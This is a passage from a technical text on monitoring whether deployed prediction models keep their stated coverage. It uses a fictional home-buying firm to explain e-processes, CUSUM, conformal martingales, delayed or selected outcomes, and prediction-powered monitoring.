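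The firm can estimate the correlation from its own record. If misses were independent and occurred at a 10% rate, the weekly count would have a variance of 40 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 3.6. If the actual variance during a period of good coverage is 10.6, the ratio is 2.95 and the correlation is 0.05. Twenty weeks of data give only a rough estimate, and the period must not include a real failure, which would inflate the estimate and make the cut-off too lenient.

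A higher cut-off also delays the response to a real change in the market, which is when misses are most likely to arrive together. In 1996 the Basle Committee accepted that a sudden change in markets could cause ten misses with the same cause, and that the right response might then be to have the bank update its model quickly. But it allowed this exception to the usual penalty only "under the most extraordinary circumstances". The firm has even less reason to be lenient when deciding whether to stop, because even if a shared cause excuses the people who built the model, the firm is still making offers based on intervals that no longer hold.

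### How long the window should be

A short window gives noisy counts, while a long one dilutes new misses with old hits. The next table compares windows of 100 and 400 sales for the home-buying firm. With cut-offs of 16 and 51 misses respectively, a sound model has about a 4% chance of a false alarm in either window. The figures assume independent misses and a single check of a full window. A firm that checks after every sale will have more false alarms.

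| | Last 100 sales | Last 400 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 16 misses | 51 misses |
| Chance of detecting 85% coverage, once all sales in the window are new | 43% | 91% |
| Chance of detecting 80% coverage, once all sales in the window are new | 87% | Over 99% |
| New sales before the average count reaches the cut-off, at 85% | Never | 220 |
| New sales before the average count reaches the cut-off, at 80% | 60 | 110 |

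The short window responds sooner to a large fall in coverage. After a fall to 80%, its average count of misses reaches the cut-off in 60 sales, while the long window takes 110 because it still contains hundreds of sales from before the change. The short window is a poor detector of a fall to 85%, however long the problem lasts, because its average count levels off at 15, below the cut-off.

Old misses cause the opposite problem. If the firm repairs its model, the misses from the faulty version stay in a 400-sale window for ten weeks. A bank's miss counts for a year, so a bank with five misses can return from amber to green when the oldest one drops out, even if its model hasn't changed. A window can also mix versions of a model. If the firm refits its model every month, each version covers about 170 sales, and a 400-sale window usually includes three versions. The firm can start a new count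 with each version, but then no version will reach the 252 outcomes needed to detect a fall to 85%.

The Basle Committee chose twelve months of data, with a formal count every quarter, as a compromise between having many observations and testing regularly. Under this rule, a bank with four misses in the latest month and none in the previous eleven is still in the green zone, although a sound model has only about a one in 23,000 chance of four or more misses in a given 20 trading days. The home-buying firm could run both windows, the short one to catch a collapse and the long one to catch a slow decline. Each window adds a chance of a false alarm, so both cut-offs would have to be somewhat higher than those in the table.

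## Checking after every outcome without too many false alarms

The false-alarm rates for a fixed window hold only if the firm checks the record once. Suppose it runs a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every month, each time on new sales. A sound model has a 0.95^12, or 54%, chance of passing all twelve tests in a year, so the firm has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. With a 10% rate per test, which the insurance-pricing blog Burning Cost describes as a common default, the chance is 72%. If the checks reuse old sales, as a moving window does, the chance grows more slowly with each added check, but it keeps growing. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if the operator repeats it indefinitely.

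One remedy is to divide a total false-alarm allowance of 5% among all the checks the firm will ever make. For example, check number i could get a share of 6/(π²i²), since these shares add up to one over an endless series. The first check then has a false-alarm rate of 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) tried this on simulated data in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. The test became much less sensitive, because the correction treats every check as a separate risk even though each one reuses most of the data from the one before.

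### A score built from bets

An e-process avoids this waste. It is a running score of evidence that the firm can check after every sale, while the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. To test a promised miss rate of 10% against a suspected rate of 15%, the firm starts the score at 1 and multiplies it after each sale:

- after a miss, by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5
- after a hit, by 0.85/0.90 = 0.944

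Each factor is the probability of the outcome at the suspected rate divided by its probability at the promised rate. The firm raises the alarm when the score reaches 20.

The score is also the balance of an imaginary gambling fund that starts with $1. Before each sale, the firm bets one-eighteenth of the fund on a miss. A miss returns ten times the stake, which is fair if the probability of a miss is 10%. After a miss, the fund is 17/18 + 10/18 = 1.5 times its previous size, and after a hit it is 17/18, or 0.944, times its previous size. The fund is unlikely to grow from $1 to $20 unless the miss rate is above the promised 10%.

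In a week with 40 sales, four misses multiply the score by 0.65, five by 1.03, six by 1.63 and eight by 4.1. Two weeks with eight misses each and one with six would therefore raise the score from 1 to about 28, which is above the alarm threshold. The score falls over a long run of ordinary weeks.

### Why false alarms stay below 5%

The guarantee has one condition: the probability of each miss, given everything that has happened so far, must be at most 10%. If that probability is q, the expected factor for the next sale is

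1.5q + 0.944(1 − q) = 0.944 + 0.556q

This is at most 1 whenever q is at most 10%, so the expected score after the next sale is no higher than the current score.

If the firm freezes the score the first time it reaches 20, the expected score can't rise, since a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game doesn't gain on average by choosing when to leave. The expected frozen score is therefore at most 1 after any number of sales. The frozen score is never negative, and it is at least 20 whenever an alarm has occurred, so 20 × P(alarm) ≤ 1 and the chance of an alarm is at most 5%. Because this holds for any number of sales, it also holds for the whole life of the model. The result is called Ville's inequality, after the French mathematician Jean Ville, who published it in 1939. In general, raising an alarm when the score reaches 1/δ limits the chance of ever raising a false one to δ.

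The proof does not require misses to be independent, and the miss probability may vary from sale to sale. But an average miss rate of 10% is not enough. In the previous section's example of clustered misses, the overall rate was exactly 10%, but it was 32% on days after a miss. The condition fails on those days, so the 5% limit no longer applies.

The home-buying firm has the same difficulty within each week. If the misses of any two homes sold in the same week have a correlation of 0.05, one miss raises the probability of another from 10% to 14.5%. The firm can solve this by betting once a week on the share of misses, for example with this factor:

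0.5 + 0.5 × (share of misses / 10%)

Four misses in 40 sales leave the score unchanged, six multiply it by 1.25, and zero misses halve it. The expected factor is at most 1 as long as the expected share of misses, given the previous weeks, is at most 10%. This holds however strongly the homes within a week depend on one another. If the true miss rate rises to 15%, this score takes roughly 20 weeks to reach 20, close to the 19 weeks calculated earlier for a single test with the same correlation. The examples below return to the simpler score for individual sales.

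Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee the condition either, because the firm's single batch of past errors may produce intervals that miss 13% of the time. The score for individual sales tends to rise when the miss rate is above 12.4%, and about one in five batches of 99 errors produces intervals that miss more often than that. If the firm can accept such a rate, it has to allow for it in the test, for example by testing 13% against 18%.

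### How long detection takes

The logarithm of the score rises by 0.405 after a miss and falls by 0.057 after a hit. If the true miss rate is 15%, the average change per sale is

0.15 × 0.405 − 0.85 × 0.057 ≈ 0.0122

The score must rise from 1 to 20 to trigger the alarm. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so at a miss rate of 15% the alarm takes about 3.0/0.0122, or 245 sales. At a miss rate of 20%, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.0354 per sale, and the alarm takes about 85 sales. These are rough averages, and the actual number of sales varies widely. At a 15% miss rate, about half of the alarms come within 200 sales, but roughly one in ten takes more than 500.

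The single test in the previous section needed 252 outcomes to catch the same fall in coverage 80% of the time. The running score would have caught it by then a little under two-thirds of the time, but the firm can check the score whenever it likes and often gets the alarm much earlier.

The firm may want separate scores for houses, for automatic offers and for misses below the interval. If it tracks five scores, each with a threshold of 20, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 25%. Raising every threshold to 100 brings the limit back to 5%, but detection then takes about 130 more sales at a 15% miss rate. The firm can also keep the 5% limit by raising the alarm when the average of the five scores reaches 20, since splitting the initial dollar among five fair bets is also a fair bet. Averaging doesn't speed up detection if only one score is rising, because that score still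 has to reach 100.

A good record makes the score slow to respond. While the miss rate is 10%, the score's logarithm falls by an average of 0.0109 per sale, so after 1,000 sales the score is down to about 1/54,000. If the miss rate then rises to 15%, the score first has to return to its starting value, and the alarm takes about 1,135 more sales instead of the 245 it would take from a fresh start. At 40 sales a week, 1,135 sales take more than six months. After 10,000 sales at the 10% miss rate, the alarm would take more than 9,000 further sales.

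### Restarting the score

In the CUSUM procedure, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, whenever the score falls below 1, the firm resets it to 1 before the next sale. The score then reflects the most suspicious recent stretch of the record, and earlier hits cannot outweigh new misses.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, instead puts a new dollar into the gambling fund before every sale:

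new score = (old score + 1) × factor

The Shiryaev–Roberts score is the sum of the scores the firm would have if it had started afresh on each past date. CUSUM uses the largest of these scores instead.

Both give up the lifetime limit on false alarms, because a procedure that keeps restarting will eventually have a bad enough run of luck to raise one, even if the model is sound. They instead guarantee a minimum average run length, which is the average number of outcomes between false alarms when nothing is wrong. Under Shiryaev–Roberts, the firm puts one dollar into the fund per sale. Since the bets are fair at best, the fund's expected value after t sales is at most t dollars. If the firm waits for the fund to reach 2,000 dollars, it must on average have put in at least 2,000 dollars by then, so the average run length is at least 2,000 sales. It is at least as long for a CUSUM with the same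 threshold, because the largest of several positive scores can't exceed their sum.

At 40 sales a week, 2,000 sales take 50 weeks, so the firm would have to accept up to about one false alarm a year. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given year could be around 60%, compared with at most 5% over the model's entire life for the score that never restarts.

By the same approximation as before, a score that starts from 1 needs about 620 sales to reach 2,000 at a miss rate of 15%. This is more than twice the 245 sales that a new e-process needs, but far fewer than the 1,135 that an e-process needs after a long good record. The estimate of 620 is too high for Shiryaev–Roberts, which reaches 2,000 after roughly 200 sales because it combines many starting dates. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2,000 raises false alarms far less often than the guarantee requires, about once in 190,000 sales if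 misses are independent. With a threshold of 25, it would have an average run length of about 2,000 and also detect a 15% miss rate in roughly 200 sales. However, the threshold of 25 relies on independence, while the guarantee for 2,000 needs only the condition on each miss given the past.

Farran restarts the score while keeping the lifetime limit by splitting the first dollar among all possible starting dates. A score that starts at sale number τ gets a share of 1/(τ(τ + 1)). These shares add up to one, so Ville's inequality still applies. But late starting dates get very small shares, so a score that starts after 10,000 good sales has to grow by a factor of two billion to trigger the alarm on its own. With the firm's bets, this would take about 1,750 sales at a 15% miss rate. That is far fewer than 9,000, but more than either procedure that accepts occasional false alarms would need.

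### E-process tests of value-at-risk

*E-backtesting* (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2025) applies this kind of score to bank forecasts. For a 99% VaR, a fair bet on a miss returns 100 times the stake. Suppose a supervisor tests the promised miss rate of 1% against a suspected 3%. The score then triples after a miss and falls by about 2% after a day without one. Three misses in the first 17 trading days push it past 20, the alarm threshold, though a supervisor counting misses over a year would still place the bank in the green zone. If the true coverage is 97%, the score takes about 230 trading days on average to raise the alarm.

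The supervisor usually doesn't know which miss rate to suspect. Wang and colleagues therefore set each stake to the share of the fund that would have made the fund grow fastest over the record so far. If the record contains no more misses than promised, the stake is zero and the score does not change. But a good record still delays detection. If the home-buying firm has 1,000 sales with a 10% miss rate followed by 500 with a 15% rate, the overall rate is 11.7%, so the firm would stake only a third of the best amount. Wang and colleagues warn that a bank could exploit this delay by reporting too much risk for a while and then too little. One option is to base the stake on a moving window of recent outcomes.

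Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) test such a window in *On E-Backtesting*. They simulated losses whose volatility rose and fell in a regular cycle, and used a forecast that left out the cycle. The score reached 20 within 1,000 days in 19% of runs when stakes were based on the last 50 days, compared with 3% when they were based on the entire record. When the forecast was too low by the same amount every day, the score reached 20 in 92% of runs with the short window and 95% with the entire record. A bank's misses tend to come in clusters, so the short window seems better for a trading portfolio.

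These simulations concern expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which replaced VaR as the standard measure in the Basel Committee's 2019 rules. The size of a miss counts here. Suppose a bank reports a 97.5% VaR of $10 million and an expected shortfall of $13 million. The return on the stake is then

(loss − VaR) / (2.5% × (expected shortfall − VaR))

and zero if the loss is below the VaR. An $11 million loss returns 13 times the stake and a $19 million loss 120 times. If the VaR forecast is correct and the bank does not understate its expected shortfall, the expected return is at most equal to the stake, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, remove the need for a VaR forecast, but they have to assume more about how losses behave over time.

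Ruodu Wang, who co-wrote *E-backtesting*, describes a trial on daily returns of the NASDAQ share index from 2005 to 2021. The score rejected forecasts based on a normal distribution within months of the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Forecasts that allowed for more extreme losses lasted longer, but the evidence against them also built up. Only a forecast deliberately set 10% above the best of these models was not rejected.

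With stakes chosen this way, actual false-alarm rates can be far below the guaranteed limit. In 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days with correct forecasts, Oestmann and Dickhaus found that the score reached 20 in only 0.1–0.2% of runs, depending on the distribution of losses, although Ville's inequality allows 5%. They therefore recommend a threshold of 3.5, which produced false alarms in 3–4% of runs. Even with this threshold, a supervisor needs 384 trading days to have an 80% chance of detecting a bank that understates its 99% VaR and expected shortfall by 20%, and 1,708 trading days, or nearly seven years, if the bank understates them by 10%.

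The home-buying firm should not copy the threshold of 3.5, which would give it a lifetime false-alarm chance of about one in four. Its stake is fixed and much closer to the best stake for a 15% miss rate, so its score varies more. With a sound model that has a 10% miss rate, the score reaches 20 about 4% of the time, which is close to the limit. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) also looks for thresholds that leave less of the allowed false-alarm chance unused. The condition behind Ville's inequality is not enough to justify a threshold below 1/δ, so the operator has to check any such threshold by simulating its own bets.

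### Betting on the errors themselves

A record of hits and misses leaves out the size of each error. If a model's typical error doubles from $10,000 to $20,000, most prices may still fall inside intervals with a $40,000 margin, so the miss count may hardly change at first. Conformal test martingales use the size of every error. They are e-processes that test the exchangeability assumption behind conformal prediction.

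After each sale, the firm ranks the new error among all the errors so far. The conformal p-value is the share of errors that are at least as large as the new one, with a random draw to break ties. If the new error is the third largest of 100, the p-value is about 0.03. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent of one another. To bet that errors are growing, the firm can multiply its score by 1.5 − p after each sale. The third-largest error multiplies the score by 1.47, an error in the middle leaves it unchanged and the smallest error roughly halves it. The average factor is 1 if p-values are evenly spread, so Ville's inequality applies. Practical versions also bet on shrinking errors and put more of the score on whichever bet has been winning.

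An alarm shows that the errors have changed, not necessarily that coverage has fallen. If the errors shrink, coverage rises, but a martingale that bets in both directions will still raise the alarm. A bad model, meanwhile, may never trigger one. If the intervals hold for only 70% of homes from the first day and nothing changes afterwards, the errors are exchangeable, so there is no change to detect. Even after a real change, the record gradually fills with new, larger errors, so the latest ones no longer stand out and the p-values return towards an even spread.

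Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated both problems with a simulated classifier whose accuracy depended on the mix of two classes. In one test, the mix changed after 100 observations and accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, but only a small fraction of 50 martingales detected the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas then changed the mix slowly, once within a range where the classifier remained accurate and once within a range where its accuracy fell substantially. The martingales behaved similarly in both cases. The only change they detected consistently was one made in large steps that lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

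Farran's PITMonitor also tests for change rather than for correct coverage. It ranks where each outcome falls within the model's full predicted distribution, which can reveal intervals that are off-centre as well as too narrow. Farran ran it on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after. It detected about as many changes as the strongest of seven standard methods, but took much longer when the change affected only part of the data. Farran also showed mathematically that a longer stable history can delay detection, while the signal fades as new data accumulate, so the monitor has limited time to catch the change.

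### Testing for harm directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed to test for the harm itself. Their method, which dates from 2021, compares the loss on live outcomes with the loss on held-out data from before deployment. The loss can be any bounded measure of error, including a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. The operator computes an upper confidence bound on the old miss rate and a lower confidence bound on the live one, and raises the alarm when

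lower bound on live miss rate > upper bound on old miss rate + tolerance

The lower bound comes from a method that stays valid however often the operator checks. If each bound has an error rate of 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method makes no assumption about how the data will change, and it still works when outcomes arrive late.

Suppose the home-buying firm's intervals missed 10% of 1,000 held-out sales, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 12.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the firm raises the alarm once it is confident that the live miss rate is above 17.5%. The tolerance is meant to keep small deteriorations from triggering the alarm.

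They tried this on image classifiers that output a set of possible labels with 90% coverage. They added three levels of fog to the images and treated a five-point fall in coverage as harmful. Only the thickest fog consistently triggered the alarm. When they made the sets larger, by aiming for 95% coverage, the fog did less damage.

Like the simple e-process, the method is slow to detect a change after a long good record, because the live miss rate is an average since deployment. If the firm has 1,000 sales with a 10% miss rate and the rate then jumps to 20%, the average needs 3,000 more sales to reach 17.5%, even before any allowance for uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a new test at every outcome, with an average run length of at least 1/δ. This version requires much more computation, because each new outcome must update all the tests already running.

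### WATCH

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to keep martingales from raising alarms over harmless changes. Their method, *WATCH*, runs two martingales. The first tracks only the inputs, which for the firm would be the features of the homes. When it detects a change in the mix of inputs, the method starts reweighting the past errors to match the new mix. The second martingale then ranks each new error against the reweighted ones.

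In the earlier example with flats and houses, suppose 80% of past sales were flats and 20% were houses, but the new mix is half and half. Each past error on a flat then gets a weight of 50/80, and each one on a house a weight of 50/20. The new errors may be larger on average, but they don't look unusual compared with the reweighted past errors. The same weights also produce wider intervals that restore overall coverage. If houses have become harder to price, the new errors still look too large after reweighting, and the second martingale rises.

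An alarm from the second martingale alone suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, which would call for a new model. If both martingales rise, the mix of homes has probably changed so much that the past data contain too little to learn from, as would happen if the firm began to value castles. The firm would then need data on the new kind of home. This distinction is less reliable if both changes happen at once.

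Prinster and colleagues tested the adaptation on data from a survey of US medical spending, where the mix of people changed after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The change was harmless, and coverage of the ordinary intervals rose. A standard martingale still raised an alarm, while WATCH narrowed its intervals, kept coverage at about 90% and raised no alarm. On images with added brightness, WATCH adapted to mild and moderate changes and raised an alarm at a severe one.

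They also changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in three data sets and measured the average number of cases before an alarm. The first two columns show procedures whose chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 1%. The last two show procedures that restart and have an average run length of 20,000.

| Data | WATCH, lifetime limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, lifetime limit | WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts | Podkopaev and Ramdas with restarts |
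|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With a lifetime limit, WATCH raised the alarm three to five times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. Most of that advantage disappeared when both methods restarted, and for bicycle rentals there was practically no difference. Standard martingales were also about as fast as WATCH in these tests, so the reweighting reduces needless alarms without speeding up detection. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method was run with a tolerance of zero, and a firm that tolerates a small loss of coverage would wait longer for an alarm.

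WATCH has no such tolerance, so it can raise the alarm at any change in the errors that the reweighting doesn't explain, even if coverage stays at 90%. A score based on misses is a more direct trigger for a breaker that has to stop automatic offers when coverage falls, and WATCH is better suited to finding out what went wrong.

Its false-alarm guarantee also requires correct weights, which in practice a second model has to estimate from the data. Prinster and colleagues later found a gap in the original proof, with the help of an AI model. Reweighted p-values can each be evenly spread and still depend on one another, which invalidates the product of bets. The corrected theorem adds the condition that new data may depend on the earlier values but not on their order. The changes that WATCH is designed to tolerate meet this condition, so the correction did not affect the experiments.

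## When outcomes are late, few or selected

The tests in the last two sections can begin only when outcomes arrive, and the home-buying firm has to wait for them. If coverage falls from 90% to 85% today, the first affected homes sell in nine weeks. The firm then takes a little over six more weeks to collect the 252 outcomes the fixed-window test needs. It learns of the problem after about 15 weeks, by which time it has issued some 1,500 valuations with faulty intervals.

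A better test can shorten only the six weeks spent collecting outcomes. After a fall to 70%, the same formula requires about 19 outcomes, or half a week of sales, so nearly all of the nine and a half weeks is spent waiting for the first outcome. After a small fall, collecting the outcomes can take longer than waiting for the first one. If misses in the same week have a correlation of 0.05, detecting a fall to 85% takes 19 weeks of sales, or 28 weeks including the wait.

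At any time the firm has about 900 valuations with pending outcomes. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) deals with systems that lack the capacity to track every pending prediction and so lose some outcomes. The choice of which cases to follow can distort the record. If the firm dropped its oldest pending cases to save effort, it would mostly lose outcomes for homes that are hard to sell.

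### Delays in other fields

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) collects typical delays from earlier work on fraud, credit, insurance and medicine. The table adds the bank and the home-buying firm for comparison.

| Prediction | Typical outcome delay |
|---|---|
| A bank's trading loss | One day |
| Home price (the invented firm) | Nine weeks |
| Card fraud | Days or weeks for many customer reports, 120–180 days for a nearly complete record |
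| Insurance claims | Months to years |
| Loan default | 12–36 months |
| Clinical outcomes | Months to years |

An insurer that sells a one-year policy can't know the year's claims until the year ends, and some claims take much longer to settle. If a loan's record takes one to three years to complete, a lender that makes 100 loans a week would make between 5,200 and 15,600 loans before the first week's records were complete. If the lender replaces its model every year, much of that record describes a model it no longer uses.

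### The first outcomes are not typical

So far, every sale has come nine weeks after the valuation. In reality some homes sell within days and others stay on the market for months, and the slow ones are often those that the firm valued too highly. Suppose 400 homes from ten weeks of valuations eventually sell as follows:

| Time from valuation to sale | Sales | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
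| Under 6 weeks | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 6–12 weeks | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Over 12 weeks | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| All | 400 | 60 | 15% |

Six weeks after each valuation, realised coverage for this group is 95%, above the stated 90%, so the firm might conclude that its intervals are too wide. After 12 weeks coverage is still 92%. It falls to its final 85% only when the slowest quarter of sales is counted.

Loans have the opposite bias. A borrower who stops paying in the fourth month has defaulted, but the lender can't record a three-year loan as repaid until the third year is over. If the lender counted only loans with a final outcome, almost all of the early outcomes would be defaults.

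To avoid comparing old cases with new ones, the firm can group valuations into cohorts by valuation date and compare each cohort with earlier ones at the same age. In the example, a miss rate of 5% is normal for sales within six weeks. If 15 of a later cohort's first 100 quick sales are misses, the firm has a strong warning long before the slow homes sell, even though 15% would be a normal final miss rate.

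Grouping by sale date is less reliable. If the firm values the same number of homes every week, each week's 40 sales include about ten quick ones, 20 medium ones and ten slow ones, and the expected miss rate is the correct 15%. If it then values twice as many homes each week, the quick sales double first. For some weeks it has 20 quick sales, 20 medium ones and ten slow ones, and the expected miss rate falls to 13%, so coverage seems to improve only because the firm is growing.

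Another remedy is to give each early outcome a weight of one divided by the chance that such a case would have an outcome by now. Take a cohort in which 320 flats and 80 houses will eventually sell, with miss rates of 5% and 30%. Past cohorts suggest that 75% of flats and 25% of houses sell within six weeks. At that point the firm has 240 flats with 12 misses and 20 houses with six, for a miss rate of 6.9%. The weighted miss rate is

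(12/0.75 + 6/0.25) / (240/0.75 + 20/0.25) = 40/400 = 10%

which is the true figure for the whole cohort. The price is some extra noise, because the 20 houses now stand for 80.

The weights work only if, among homes of the same type, the slow ones miss no more often than the quick ones. They can't correct the first example if the homes sold slowly because the firm had overvalued them. They also depend on past selling times, and homes take longer to sell when the market weakens. If only 10 of the 80 houses sell in the first six weeks, with three misses, the same weights give a miss rate of 7.8% instead of 10%. Solozobov similarly warns that a change in how fast customers report fraud would distort any extrapolation from early reports.

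The betting score has this problem too. If misses tend to arrive first, the chance that the next outcome is a miss can exceed 10% early on, which breaks the score's guarantee even though the cohort's final miss rate is exactly 10%. The firm could wait until a cohort is nearly complete before betting on its outcomes, but then detection would take months.

### Some outcomes never arrive

Sixty of the firm's 100 weekly valuations never lead to a sale. The record can therefore be wrong even after the firm has waited for every sale. Suppose 80 of the 100 homes would sell for a price inside their interval and 20 for a price outside it. If 45% of the first group and 20% of the second find a buyer, the firm records 36 hits and four misses. Its realised coverage is 90%, exactly as stated, but coverage over all 100 homes would have been 80%. In general,

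observed miss rate = true miss rate × (share of misses with an outcome / share of all cases with an outcome)

In this example, the miss rate among sold homes is 20% × (20%/40%) = 10%. The firm can't calculate the correction from its own sales because it doesn't know how many of the unsold homes would have been misses. With 36 hits and four misses recorded among 100 valuations, it can conclude from the record alone only that overall coverage is between 36% and 96%.

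A lender has the same gap in its data, since applicants it turns down never get the chance to repay. Its record may be accurate for the people it approves but provide little evidence about those it would approve only under a looser rule.

Firms that buy homes, as Zillow once did, also depend on whether the owner accepts their offer. Owners often know about a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour that isn't in the model's data, so they are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose the firm makes 1,000 offers, with 50 prices below the interval, 900 inside and 50 above. If owners accept 60%, 30% and 10% of these offers respectively, the firm buys 305 homes, of which 30 are low misses and five are high ones. Coverage among those homes is 88.5%, close to the 90% for all offers, but the rate of low misses has nearly doubled, from 5% to 9.8%.

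The firm also selects cases when it sends automatic offers only for narrow intervals. This selection is easier to correct for because the firm knows the rule. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) demonstrates such a correction on electricity prices, using intervals only when the previous outcome was below a threshold. Among the selected intervals, those from standard adaptive methods missed too often, while those from a method designed for the selected cases had a miss rate close to the target. Such methods cannot correct for selection based on information that owners have and the firm lacks.

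### Early signs

Some evidence arrives before the final outcome. If buyers and sellers typically agree on a price four weeks before the sale is complete, the firm can use the agreed price and cut its 15-week delay to 11 weeks. Agreements sometimes collapse, perhaps because the buyer's bank values the home below that price, so the firm should also record the final price and check how often one price falls inside the interval and the other outside.

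An asking price can reveal a likely miss even earlier. If an owner has cut the price to $350,000 and still can't find a buyer, an interval that starts at $360,000 will almost certainly miss. But asking prices mainly reveal misses in which the sale price falls below the interval, and a firm that counted these before the hits were known would overstate its miss rate. It is safer to compare the share of homes with such price cuts to the usual share after the same amount of time.

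Lenders can similarly watch for missed first payments, and card companies for complaints. Solozobov points out that such signals, including complaints and the share of decisions that staff overrule, also change with company policy, the season and the number of staff. They can be a reason to investigate, but they don't measure coverage.

### Paying for outcomes

The firm can also pay appraisers to visit a random sample of the homes it values. Suppose it samples 40 of each week's 100 valuations and the appraisers report within a week. It would wait one week and collect outcomes for a little over six, so it would detect the fall to 85% after about seven weeks instead of 15. By then it would have issued roughly 730 valuations instead of 1,500. At $500 a visit, the audit would cost $20,000 a week. It would also remove both biases, because the sample includes homes that will sell slowly or never.

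The betting score can use these audits without losing its guarantee. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) applies such a score to an AI question-answering service and places a stake of zero on any case that the operator has decided in advance not to check, which leaves the score unchanged. The decision has to come first because, if the firm sent appraisers only where an agent had already complained about the valuation, it would find many misses even with sound intervals.

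An appraisal is an opinion about the price, though, and has an error of its own. If the firm's errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval of plus or minus $40,000 corresponds to a standard deviation of about $24,300. Let the appraisers' errors be independent of the firm's, with a standard deviation of $15,000. The difference between the two figures then has a standard deviation of

√(24,300² + 15,000²) ≈ $28,600

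and only 84% of appraisals fall inside perfectly sound intervals. A firm that expected 90% would soon raise a false alarm. It first has to learn the normal figure, for example by appraising homes that later sell and comparing the appraisals with the prices.

This noise also delays detection. When larger valuation errors reduce true coverage from 90% to 85%, coverage measured against appraisals falls from 84% to about 79.5%. Detecting this smaller fall takes about 470 appraisals instead of 252, which increases the total time from seven weeks to nearly 13. The audit then loses most of its time advantage over waiting for sales, though it still covers the homes that never sell.

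The audit works best when the appraisers' errors are independent of the model's. Appraisers who see the firm's estimate may adjust their own figures towards it, so the firm should hide it from them. Appraisers also base their figures partly on recent sales of similar homes. If prices have just started to fall, the appraiser's figure and the model's may both be too high, and the audit will not reveal the error.

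### Pooling small groups

With eight house sales a week, the firm would need about 31 weeks to collect 252 outcomes for houses alone. If coverage has fallen to 85% for every type of home, pooling houses with flats cuts this to about six weeks. If coverage instead falls to 70% for houses and stays at 90% for flats, overall coverage is 86%, and the firm would need about 386 pooled sales, or nearly ten weeks, to detect the fall. Using house sales alone, it would detect the problem in under three weeks, because the fall is so much larger. Pooling therefore speeds up detection when the groups fail for the same reason but slows it when one fails alone, so the firm needs both pooled and separate counts, with a slightly higher threshold for each.

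The firm can also pool model versions, since a separate count for each monthly version would never reach 252 outcomes. Dubey and Huo instead run one score across all versions and never reset it. For each new version, the operator draws fresh test cases to calculate an upper limit on its miss rate. The score grows only when misses exceed that limit. In replays of a language model's stored answers, the score raised the alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 cases where an independent check had found the change harmful, and in none of the 222 cases where the change was harmless or there was no change.

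With 100 test cases and a target miss rate of 10%, Dubey and Huo's limit is 17.5%, so a home-buying firm with the same settings would not detect a rise to 15%, however long it lasted. Their guarantee allows for late outcomes only if the configuration stays the same, so it doesn't cover a firm that refits every month and waits nine weeks for its sales.

### A few true outcomes and many estimated ones

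Prediction-powered monitoring uses a second model to estimate the missing outcomes and a small number of true outcomes to correct its mistakes. Suppose the firm values 400 homes in a month and obtains true outcomes for a random 80. For the other 320, the second model estimates that 12% of the intervals missed. Among the 80 homes with true outcomes, the same model finds eight misses, or 10%, when there were really 12, or 15%. It was five percentage points too low, so the firm adds five points to the estimate:

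12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%

On average this gives the right answer even if the second model is poor, because the random sample measures the model's bias and the firm subtracts it. A good second model makes the estimate more precise. If n cases have true outcomes, N have only estimates, and the true and estimated misses have a correlation of r, the best weighting multiplies the variance by

1 − r² × N/(N + n)

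With a correlation of 0.7, this is 1 − 0.49 × 0.8 = 0.61, and the 80 true outcomes are equivalent to about 132. If the correlation is 0.3, they are equivalent to only 86.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds this estimate to Podkopaev and Ramdas's test of the average loss since deployment. The operator may adjust the weight on the estimated outcomes over time, but only using past data. The limit on false alarms then holds however inaccurate the second model is.

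One experiment tested the prediction-powered monitor on an image classifier while noise was gradually added to the images. Each step provided one true label and 15 estimated ones. The average loss passed the permitted level at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor without true labels raised no alarm. In a second experiment, with a language model that answered questions, the loss passed the limit at step 280. The prediction-powered monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about step 530. The alarm came earlier when a stronger model estimated the labels, on average at step 450 with the strongest of five models and step 509 with the weakest.

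These reductions are useful, but the monitor still took 160 steps, down from 200, in the first experiment, where Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. The true labels also arrived immediately. The home-buying firm can't use nine-week-old sales to correct this week's estimates, because the second model's bias may have changed since then. It needs quick audits to get the true outcomes, and it can then use the estimates to reduce the number of audits it buys.

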